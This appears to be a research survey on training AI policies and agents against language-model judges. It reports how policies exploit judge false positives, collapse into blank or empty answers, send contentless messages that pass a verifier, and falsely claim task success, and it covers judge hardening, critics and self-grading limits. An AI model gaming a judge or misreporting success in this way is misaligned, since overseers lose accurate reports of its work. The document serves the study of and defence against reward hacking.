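A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy on the policy's usual answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. Yet the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in only one. Fine-tuning had also made the judge more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns, raising the acceptance rate from 13% to 63% for one and from 37% to 61% for the other.

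A judge's size also did not predict how easily it could be fooled. A judge with half a billion parameters, trained specifically to compare answers, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted one pattern on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the others.

Exposure predicts only the first takeover. Once a pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Another pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In four of the runs with two patterns, the pattern that took over first had the lower FPR. In three of these four, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300.

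### What happens without seeding

The main weakness of the experiment is that it relied on seeding. In three runs without it, the policy exploited nothing. Even if a judge had accepted all 14 patterns, their exposure would have been below 0.03, about one seventieth of the level at which takeovers began. The results also come from one small policy and one kind of maths problem. The threshold of 1.92 would probably change with the number of responses per step or the learning rate.

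Seeding a policy with failures is less artificial in a pipeline that begins with fine-tuning on data the judge has filtered, because the failures left in that data are the kinds the judge passes. If the same judge later provides the reward, the policy has already practiced producing them when reinforcement learning starts. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which 1.2% of the training examples contained hacking. Of six models that imitated these examples, two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

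Exploitation can also start without such help when the wrong answers look reasonable. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using a judge's confidence that the answer was correct as the reward. The judges saw no reference answer, as is usual for judges of agents. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then tracked how many wrong answers passed.

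The table shows results for the policy with half a billion parameters. The later FPR is an average over steps 101 to 150, and the accuracy is measured on 200 problems not used in training.

| Judge | FPR at start | Later FPR | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
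| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Every judge stayed the same but became much less reliable, because the policy moved towards the wrong answers that the judge accepted. The OLMo-2 1B judge started with a *J* of about 0.37. If its errors had been random, they would only have slowed learning, but the policy lost almost all of its ability.

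Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The flat accuracy with the best judge is harder to interpret, because correct rewards did not measurably improve this policy within 150 steps either. The judges did limit the larger policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but none of the judges produced a clear gain.

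*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides evidence from larger models too. It trained policies against rubrics and regraded their answers with a panel of stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and about 64% by the end. The pattern was the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel's scores for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, while its scores for a policy trained with a stronger judge kept improving to the end.

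### Agents and judges of agents

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps, provides the clearest case with an agent. Its verifier uses code to check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to check free text. When the developers used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to send messages to the user with no meaningful information that still passed the language model's check. This happened on search tasks, where the verifier examines only the final message. Adding a check on the messages' style stopped the behavior.

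In a test on 450 hand-labelled trajectories, 99% of the attempts the verifier passed were real successes. But those trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of how well the verifier judges the messages an agent produces after training against it.

A judge that grades images can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model decided whether a robot had completed an assembly task. The agent collected more and more reward from false positives but never completed the task.

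For agents that use computers, a false claim of success is a more likely problem than meaningless text. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for such agents, finds that the judges' dominant error is accepting incomplete tasks because they rely more on the agent's written history than on the screen. Agents also make false claims without seeding, like the one that reported applying a search filter after several failed attempts. If 10% of an agent's attempts ended in a false claim and the judge passed 20% of those, the exposure with 256 attempts per step would be 5.1. Lyu and colleagues did not test agents, and these percentages are hypothetical, but a developer could measure both before training.

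An agent can exploit a judge's errors without any change to its model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The system eventually told the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge scored highly. The scores rose, although the passage added no information.

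### The kind of error and its rate

Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion from 58 studies is that the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how often it makes one. The random and persistent errors described in the previous section usually slow training or reduce accuracy somewhat. False positives that the policy can trigger may stop progress or destroy the model's ability, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

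In controlled experiments, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. A model trained with it solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a different word triggered the error, performance levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the extra reward over an honest attempt was too small.

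Policies also collapse when nobody has deliberately weakened the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty opening phrase, which the judge accepted as correct. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers, and the pattern became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five runs used the same judge, so its error rate alone cannot explain the difference. The difference probably depended on whether the policy happened to produce a blank answer early enough for training to reinforce it.

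A judge's accuracy still matters. In Wang's experiments, the judges that were best at telling right from wrong answers at the start were generally fooled least by the end. This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. The type of mistake probably explains the difference. Wang's policies fooled the judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which are common in an accuracy test on the policy's answers. The patterns Lyu and colleagues found hardly ever appear in such a test, so it cannot show how a judge handles them.

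Some judges that make errors are also safe to train against. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of a rule-based system, with an exact score available for every explanation. The models exploited some of the flawed verifiers, but errors did no harm when better explanations still ranked above worse ones. The errors of a language-model judge were among the harmless ones. This is expected with group comparison, which rewards an attempt for scoring higher than the others, not for its absolute score. However, the result covers only one task and one training method, and a judge that ranks early outputs correctly may not do so for later ones.

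The evidence for Gupta and Joshi's conclusion is strong but narrow. It relies heavily on Qwen models and maths, and several of the important results depend on a single policy and judge. The evidence on agents is even more limited. *Gaia2* describes its case in a paragraph and does not report how often the problem occurred.

### Can developers retrain the judge?

All of these policies trained against a fixed judge. Developers could instead retrain the judge on the policy's new outputs, so that it learns to reject each exploit as it appears. Some evidence supports this approach, but its success depends on where the labels for the new outputs come from.

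In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a web agent with a judge that had learned from 12,200 attempts by their own agent and by agents trained with other methods. Code labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The judge, with 8 billion parameters, was right about 80% of the time, compared with just over 70% for GPT-4. The agent's success rate on 165 test tasks rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. The improvement is real because the benchmark's own checks graded the test, not the judge.

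This shows that an agent can learn a lot from a judge trained on relevant attempts, even when the judge makes many errors. It is weaker evidence for continually retraining the judge, because Qi and colleagues do not describe updating it while the agent trained. They also limited how far the policy could move in each phase, which may have kept its outputs close to ones the judge could grade.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the judge at every step of training on maths problems. With a frozen judge, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the reward approached its maximum. With an updated judge, accuracy did not collapse and ended at about 58%, so updating prevented serious damage but added little ability. The reported average gain was only 0.54%.

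Each update used one correct answer and one wrong answer to the same problem. A rule-based checker picked the correct answer by comparing the policy's outputs with a reference, and another model altered that answer to produce the wrong one. In a separate test, 96% of the answers the checker accepted were correct, but it missed more than a third of the correct answers. The method needs reference answers, which most of the tasks for which developers use a judge do not have. The wrong answers also do not come from the policy, so they may not resemble its exploits.

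Judge hardening trains the judge on known exploits labelled as failures. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject those answers. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it on two datasets. A new search against the hardened judge still found text that made it accept wrong answers 8.75% to 31% of the time.

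Whether the agent learns to exploit a remaining weakness depends on how often the judge passes its attempts. If the judge passes 20% of all attempts, a pattern with a false positive rate (FPR) of 8.75% scores below average and dies out. If the agent almost never succeeds and the judge passes only 5%, the same pattern scores above average and can spread. A judge hardened well enough for moderately difficult tasks may therefore fail on very difficult ones.

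When one exploit is blocked, the agent can switch to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that had originally become dominant, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and another pattern took over. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the same pattern as before still became dominant.

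When a judge grades with a rubric, developers can change the criteria instead of the judge. *CARE* (2026) compares this with the standard practice of updating a reward model with new human feedback, which is slow and expensive. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents, keeps adding rules that penalise the hacking it detects during training. These rules can close loopholes quickly, but only after the system has recognised an answer as an exploit.

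Exploits are easy to recognise when the answers are absurd. A blank response to a maths problem is always wrong, so developers can label thousands without checking each one. But a false report of a purchase looks just like a true one, so someone or something has to check the order. If the judge labels the new attempts itself, it will probably mark the most convincing failures as successes, and retraining will reinforce the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on the same shortcuts.

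Labels from people avoid this problem, but a small set may not be enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item sample. On the full set of 54 items, the same judge matched the labels on 51.9%.

Retraining also leaves the criteria unchanged. Gupta and Joshi report that when a strong judge graded the rubric-trained policies, the share of wrongly credited criteria did not grow. Yet judges that compared the answers without the rubric preferred those of the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Although the strong judge had applied the rubric more reliably, the rubric did not describe a better answer.

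## What a fixed judge can and cannot teach

An agent trained repeatedly on whatever one fixed judge approves can pick up the judge's mistakes without exploiting any particular loophole, because its behaviour moves towards the judge's standard of correctness. Most of this change is improvement while the agent is much weaker than the judge, but as the agent approaches the judge's level, more of what it learns is the judge's error.

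### Convergence to the judge's beliefs

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simple learner, a linear regression that estimates unknown numbers from noisy data. The learner starts with a small set of real data. In each later round, it generates new data from its current estimate, a verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the learner fits a new estimate to the accepted points alone. The verifier has its own assumption about the unknown numbers and accepts points that are close enough to what this assumption predicts.

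Suppose a model is learning to estimate a single number. The true value is 1.0, the judge's estimate is 0.8, and the model's starting estimate is 0.3. The model's answers scatter around its estimate with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge accepts any answer between 0.5 and 1.1. In the first round, the judge accepts about a quarter of the answers, and their average, 0.67, becomes the model's new estimate. After three more rounds, the estimate reaches 0.80 and stays there. The table adds two other starting points and assumes so many answers per round that random variation is negligible.

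| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Training cuts the error of the model that starts at 0.3 from 0.7 to 0.2, but more training with this judge cannot reduce it below that. The model that starts at 1.0 is already right, and training makes it wrong. The model that starts at 1.3 improves and then gets worse. Its error is 0.07 after one round, so a developer who stopped there would have a better model than one who continued.

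Yi and colleagues prove the general result. If θ₀ is the first estimate, θₖ the estimate after *k* rounds and θ_c the judge's belief, then

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise,

where ρ is a constant below 1. The noise vanishes if the amount of accepted data grows from round to round. A stricter judge speeds up the convergence but does not change where it ends.

In their analysis, the early gains come mainly from reducing the chance errors of a model fitted to little real data. The filter removes the answers that least fit the judge's belief, which makes the model's estimate less variable but pulls it towards that belief. With an unbiased judge, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. With a slightly biased judge, the early gains level off or partly reverse, and with a strongly biased one, the model ends up worse than it started.

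The proof assumes that the judge never changes, that the learner gets no new real data and that there is a single true answer, but agent tasks usually have many good solutions. A judge that accepted all of them and nothing else would have no bias in this sense, even if it could not have found any of them itself. Unlike this kind of filtering, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts most often, which need not be the judge's central estimate.

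The experiments support the early gains better than the predicted end result. In a simulation of the regression, the estimate did converge to the belief of a biased judge. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and had another network keep the most realistic 10% of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker filters, quality plateaued earlier or declined.

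In a third test, a small language model trained repeatedly on the best eighth of its own news summaries, and its scores rose before levelling off. But the filter ranked the summaries by their overlap with human-written references, which is also how the final test scored them. The filter therefore introduced no error for the model to converge to, so the plateau must have another cause.

A judge that gives graded scores may pass on more than its view of the task. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hidden traits that pass from a judge to a student through scores alone. The judge scores a list the student wrote by how likely the judge would be to write it. The student is therefore rewarded for resembling the judge in every respect that affects this likelihood. The effect is probably weaker with pass or fail verdicts, which contain much less information.

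The Agent-as-Annotators student also scored lower than the model that taught and judged it, but it went through only one round of imitation, so its score is weak evidence of the level it would finally reach with repeated training.

### Scores for agents below and above the judge's level

The pull towards the judge's own answers is easiest to see when they serve as the answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded models this way, using their recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges scored models less accurate than themselves too high and more accurate models too low.

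Both effects follow from counting. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and grades two models, one weaker and one stronger than itself.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model answers correctly | 60 | 90 |
| Of these, the judge also answers correctly | 55 | 77 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 9 | 4 |
| Score according to the judge | 64 | 81 |

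The weaker model loses 5 points because the judge marks some of its correct answers wrong, but it gains 9 for mistakes it shares with the judge. The stronger model loses 13 points for the same reason and gains only 4, because it makes few mistakes. A perfect model would score 80 and an exact copy of the judge would score 100, so using this key as a reward would train a model to copy the judge.

Language models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they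 came from different companies, so replacing the judge with a better model from another company does not remove the problem.

Scoring models by their agreement with a judge can even reverse their ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for questions with two options when every model gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. If the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, a model that is right on 90 scores 90, because it agrees with the judge on the 80 both get right and the 10 both get wrong. A model that is right on 95 scores only 85. Each additional correct answer lowers the score because the model no longer shares that mistake with the judge.

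A fixed judge limits an agent most when it grades attempts against its own answers. Judges of agents normally read the attempt before grading it, so a good attempt can show them something they would not have worked out themselves. Whether this happens depends on how well they can check what they read.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Better agents make fewer mistakes, but a judge may miss a larger share of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and then check one another's solutions without a reference answer. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

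Filtering achieves very little when the judge's false positive rate is 83%. If the stronger model solves 80% of problems, a filter that keeps every correct solution and 83% of the wrong ones raises the share of correct solutions only to 83%. If the weaker model solves 40% of problems, the same judge could raise its share to 68%. The judge's *J* is at most 0.17 with the stronger model and 0.68 with the weaker one.

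The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes. The stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that looks for inconsistencies won't find any in such a solution.

In this comparison, the judge and the stronger model both belong to the Qwen family and the weaker model does not, so some of the fall may come from that shared origin. But Zhou and colleagues found the same trend for nearly all the judges they tested, in general knowledge and logical reasoning as well as maths.

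A more capable judge does not always help. On problems of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions. On hard maths problems, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When strong models wrote the solutions, filtering with GPT-4o was barely better than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points.

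Hard problems also caused the judges to reject correct solutions, because the judges tended to solve the problem themselves and use their own solution as an answer key, like those above. Of these rejections, 39.1% involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that relies on its own answer in this way cannot recognise a better one.

These measurements compare different finished models, whereas training changes one model gradually. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this decline directly during reinforcement learning. Wang's experiments with frozen judges come closest, and the policy's accuracy on new problems did not measurably improve in any of their 12 combinations of policy and judge. But only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems (58.5%, compared with the policy's 61%). The experiments also could not separate the effect of the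 judge's accuracy from the effect of the difference in ability between judge and policy.

Judges trained for grading can also become less accurate when they grade stronger models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to olympiad-style maths problems. The training solutions came from models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. On solutions from models that solved 42% to 50%, the judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those solutions than judges trained on the weaker models' solutions. Training on stronger models' solutions can therefore help a judge keep up to some extent, but this method needs problems with known answers, so that the training labels are right even when the judge is wrong.

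### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that is too unreliable to supply training rewards may still help a developer estimate how often an agent succeeds. The judge grades all the attempts, and people label a small random sample. If the judge passes 50% of all attempts, but its pass rate on the sample is 12 percentage points higher than the people's, the corrected estimate is 38%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the judge's usefulness here depends on how many human labels it saves.

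Dorner and colleagues show that the answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, a developer can divide the number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

The main theorem shows that if a judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

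A judge with 90% accuracy can save at most half the labels when the agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts. This is partly because a judge that passes everything would be just as accurate while providing no information. A more careful judge with the same accuracy makes as many errors as the agent has failures, so its verdicts are a poor guide to which attempts failed. The same limit applies to very hard tasks, where the agent fails 90% of the time, because the roles of pass and fail can be swapped. It holds even if the judge is far more capable than the agent.

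Rosset and colleagues measured the error rates of web judges on a set of 140 attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts and a developer would need 1,000 human labels without a judge. At the measured error rates, the developer would need about 940 labels with the WebVoyager judge using GPT-4o, and about 780 with the same judge using GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier is accurate enough that the theorem's limit does not apply, but the developer would still need about 420 labels.

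In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the saving on a large multiple-choice exam exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chat answers, the saving was just under a factor of two.

The theorem is about measuring an agent and sets no limit on what the agent can learn. It affects training indirectly, because developers need human labels to check whether the judge still works as the agent improves, and the judge cannot replace most of those labels. As Dorner and colleagues note, the main exception is that the limit need not hold when judging is substantially easier than doing the task.

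### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

A judge can guide an agent to become more capable than the judge itself if it can recognise success that it could not achieve. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to check them by multiplying. Many agent tasks also have parts that are easier to check than to do. A judge that could not fix a bug can still see that the tests now pass, and one that could not complete an online purchase can still read the order confirmation.

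Other claims are as hard to check as they are to establish. To confirm that an agent bought the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, a judge has to know the price of every other such cereal. An agent's report that it found all the relevant emails, or that a task is impossible, is just as hard to check. The deciding evidence may be somewhere the agent never looked, and so missing from the trajectory.

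One request can combine claims the judge checks reliably with claims it doesn't. An agent could become better than its judge at completing purchases while remaining no better than the judge at comparing prices, because the judge grades only the purchases reliably. The judge's average accuracy would not show this difference.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the stronger model in each pair of models solved 60% to 74% of the programming problems and visual puzzles, but was right 76% to 91% of the time when it judged whether a proposed answer was correct. These figures overstate the advantage of checking. The same model proposed the answers, so calling every answer correct would already have been right about 60% to 74% of the time.

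### References and hints

A reference answer can make checking easy even when the task is hard, because the judge only has to compare two answers. Reference solutions helped GPT-4 a great deal in Zheng and colleagues' maths tests. The fall in the catch rate from 68% to 17% occurred without references, and Gupta and Joshi leave open whether judges with references decline similarly. Hard items still reduce accuracy when graders have references. In one benchmark Gupta and Joshi describe, general-purpose models lost about 20 points on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

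For agents, a reference works best when the right outcome is known before the attempt begins. If the pipeline has put a particular appointment into a simulated calendar, a weak judge can check whether a much stronger agent found it. Unlike tasks in a live shop, SENTINEL's banking tasks come close to this because they have a rulebook.

When a model produces the reference by doing the task itself, that model's ability, rather than the judge's, limits what agents can learn. If the task is to find the cheapest cereal and the model picks the wrong one, the judge will fail every agent that finds a cheaper one. Evaluation hints fall between these cases. Given a hint that a comment should appear on a certain page, the judge can check that page, which can help it grade an agent stronger than the hint's author. But a hint that names the cheapest product will be wrong if its author missed a cheaper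 one.

Reference answers are least useful for tasks with many good answers, such as a research report or a tactful email. A judge that follows the reference closely will mark down a better answer for being different. This may have happened with the tool plans in Verma and colleagues' tests.

### Critics for weaker judges

Debate is a way to help a weaker judge grade answers. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. The weaker judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline was the same procedure without the critic, so the judge read only the proposer's side.

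The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the measure that weights passes and failures equally.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
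| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while its false negative rate hardly changed. This helps with filtering, where false positives do the most damage. But the gain depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

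The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31% of cases and mostly summarised what the two sides had claimed. The experiment had only five pairs, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it cannot show which one matters more.

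Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A pipeline could therefore get most of the gain from a single critique of each attempt. Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and did not train a model on them, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to produce answers with errors that the critic also misses.

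The method suits tasks where a wrong answer has a flaw that the critic can point to and the judge can confirm. In programming, the critic may point to an input for which the program gives the wrong output. Elasky and colleagues suggest that critics could also help with research plans or long texts, where problems are scattered and hard for a judge to find alone, but they did not test this.

For an agent that shops online, a critic could make some of the hardest claims easier to check. If the agent reports that it bought the cheapest cereal, a critic with access to the shop could look for a cheaper one and give the judge the link. The judge could then reject the claim by checking only that page. If the critic finds nothing, the claim may still be false, because the critic may have missed the same cheaper cereal as the agent.

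## Training when no stronger judge exists

For the most capable model, the judge has to be the model itself, an earlier copy of it, or another model of similar ability. This is the bootstrapping problem, in which the pipeline needs a judge good enough to guide improvement before it has produced a model that good.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-grading can work if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. Let *A*(*f*) be the average score of model *f*'s answers, and *A*(*f* | *g*) the average score after judge *g* has selected or reweighted those answers. Then

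gap(*f*, *g*) = *A*(*f* | *g*) − *A*(*f*).

In self-improvement, *f* and *g* are the same model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40 of 100 attempts. When it judges its own answers, it passes 30 of the 40 right ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 answers that pass, 30 are right, or 67%. The gap is the increase from 40% to 67%, or 27 points, and a model that learned to imitate the passed answers perfectly would improve by that much. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 60 points, which gives 44%.

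When a judge grades answers to a single problem as pass or fail, the gap equals *s*(1 − *s*)*J*/*q*, where *s* is the model's success rate, *J* is Youden's index and *q* is the share of answers that pass. The gap is zero if *J* is zero. It is also zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, because then no answer is better than another.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and graded each once. On school maths problems, when the models reasoned before each verdict, the gap was 1.6 points for a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters, 4.1 points for one with 7 billion and 3.6 points for one with 72 billion. The relative gap, averaged over problems, was 4%, 14% and 22% respectively. Larger models therefore achieved a larger share of the improvement still available to them, although this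 trend was unreliable in models already tuned for chat.

The team concludes that small models cannot improve themselves, but in the full results, two of the three models it names as examples, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, gained up to 4.6 and 2.3 points respectively when the score was the probability they gave to the word "Correct".

### Where the gap disappears

On trivia questions, selection raised the Qwen2 models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, even for the largest, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a fact will usually produce it, and one that hasn't cannot check whether an answer is right.

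A check that is easy in principle helps only if the model can carry it out. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but on four-by-four puzzles, Qwen2 7B gained nothing from grading its own answers. Llama 3 70B did slightly worse when its own grades were used to select answers, while Qwen2 72B improved from 9% to 26%.

Later work on facts complicates the trivia result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, but the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices and basketball scores. When an event had moderate coverage, they could often recognise a figure they could not produce.

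A model may still be unable to teach itself those facts. In the main tests, models had to reject wrong answers that the researchers supplied, whereas in self-training a model has to reject its own wrong answers, which it already finds plausible. Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on altered versions of some facts. The models then gave the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. A judge with this weakness could reward an agent for quoting a shop's former returns policy.

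### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues also had four Qwen1.5 models grade their own answers, train on the ones that passed and repeat the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on school maths, and in about four on harder problems. Larger models stopped improving just as quickly as smaller ones. The two smaller models' first-round gains came partly from learning the required answer format.

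If grading errors were random, accuracy would keep rising past this plateau. In the example above, the judge passes right answers three times as often as wrong ones, so each round would triple the ratio of right to wrong answers, and accuracy would rise from 40% to 67%, 86% and then 95%. But a model tends to repeat its grading errors. Suppose that on a second problem the same model favors a particular wrong answer, passing 25% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones.

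| Round | First problem | Second problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 7% | 46% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% | 49% |

The average levels off at 50% because the model ends up always right on the first problem and always wrong on the second. The chance that at least one of ten attempts at the second problem succeeds falls from 99% at the start to 22% after three rounds.

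Song and colleagues observed the same loss. Over successive rounds, the model did better with one attempt per problem but worse with many. The loss disappeared when true answers replaced the model's verdicts. The loss remained when Qwen1.5 72B graded the 7-billion-parameter model, because the larger judge also repeatedly accepted the same wrong answers.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the plateau with two equations. *U*ₛ is the model's uncertainty about an ordinary answer, and *U*ᵥ its uncertainty about the best of several answers, which it selects itself. Training reduces both:

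d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E* and d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*,

where *E* grows with the difference between them and α is larger than β. The ordinary answers improve faster than the selected ones, so the difference shrinks exponentially and improvement stops. In the simplest case, where *E* is proportional to the difference, the total reduction in *U*ₛ is α/(α − β) times the starting difference. If *U*ₛ starts at 1.0, *U*ᵥ at 0.8 and α is twice β, both end at 0.6. The model improves by twice the original gap because its selected answers get better too, but it cannot go on indefinitely.

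Sun and colleagues assume these equations and fit them to training runs, so the fit describes the plateau but doesn't explain it. Their measure is also a weak guide to correctness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has very low uncertainty and would appear highly capable.

### Agents that write their own checks

The clearest success with agents uses code rather than the model's judgment to determine whether an attempt worked. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B both to write tasks and to attempt them. To write a task, the model first explores the environment with the available tools, for example by looking up a customer and that customer's orders in a simulated shop. It then writes a request, a program that checks the result, a sample solution and three plausible attempts that should fail.

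The pipeline keeps a task only if the program runs, accepts the solution and rejects all three failure cases. In the shop, 5.2% of the proposed tasks survived. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but favoured lenient programs, some of which passed an agent that had done nothing. Requiring the program to reject the failure cases removed those lenient programs.

The team trained the model on its own successful attempts at 800 tasks per environment. They compared the result with an earlier method in which the same model proposes tasks without exploring and judges the attempts by reading them. They graded the final tests with the existing benchmarks' own checks.

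| Environment | Before training | Model judges attempts | Code checks attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

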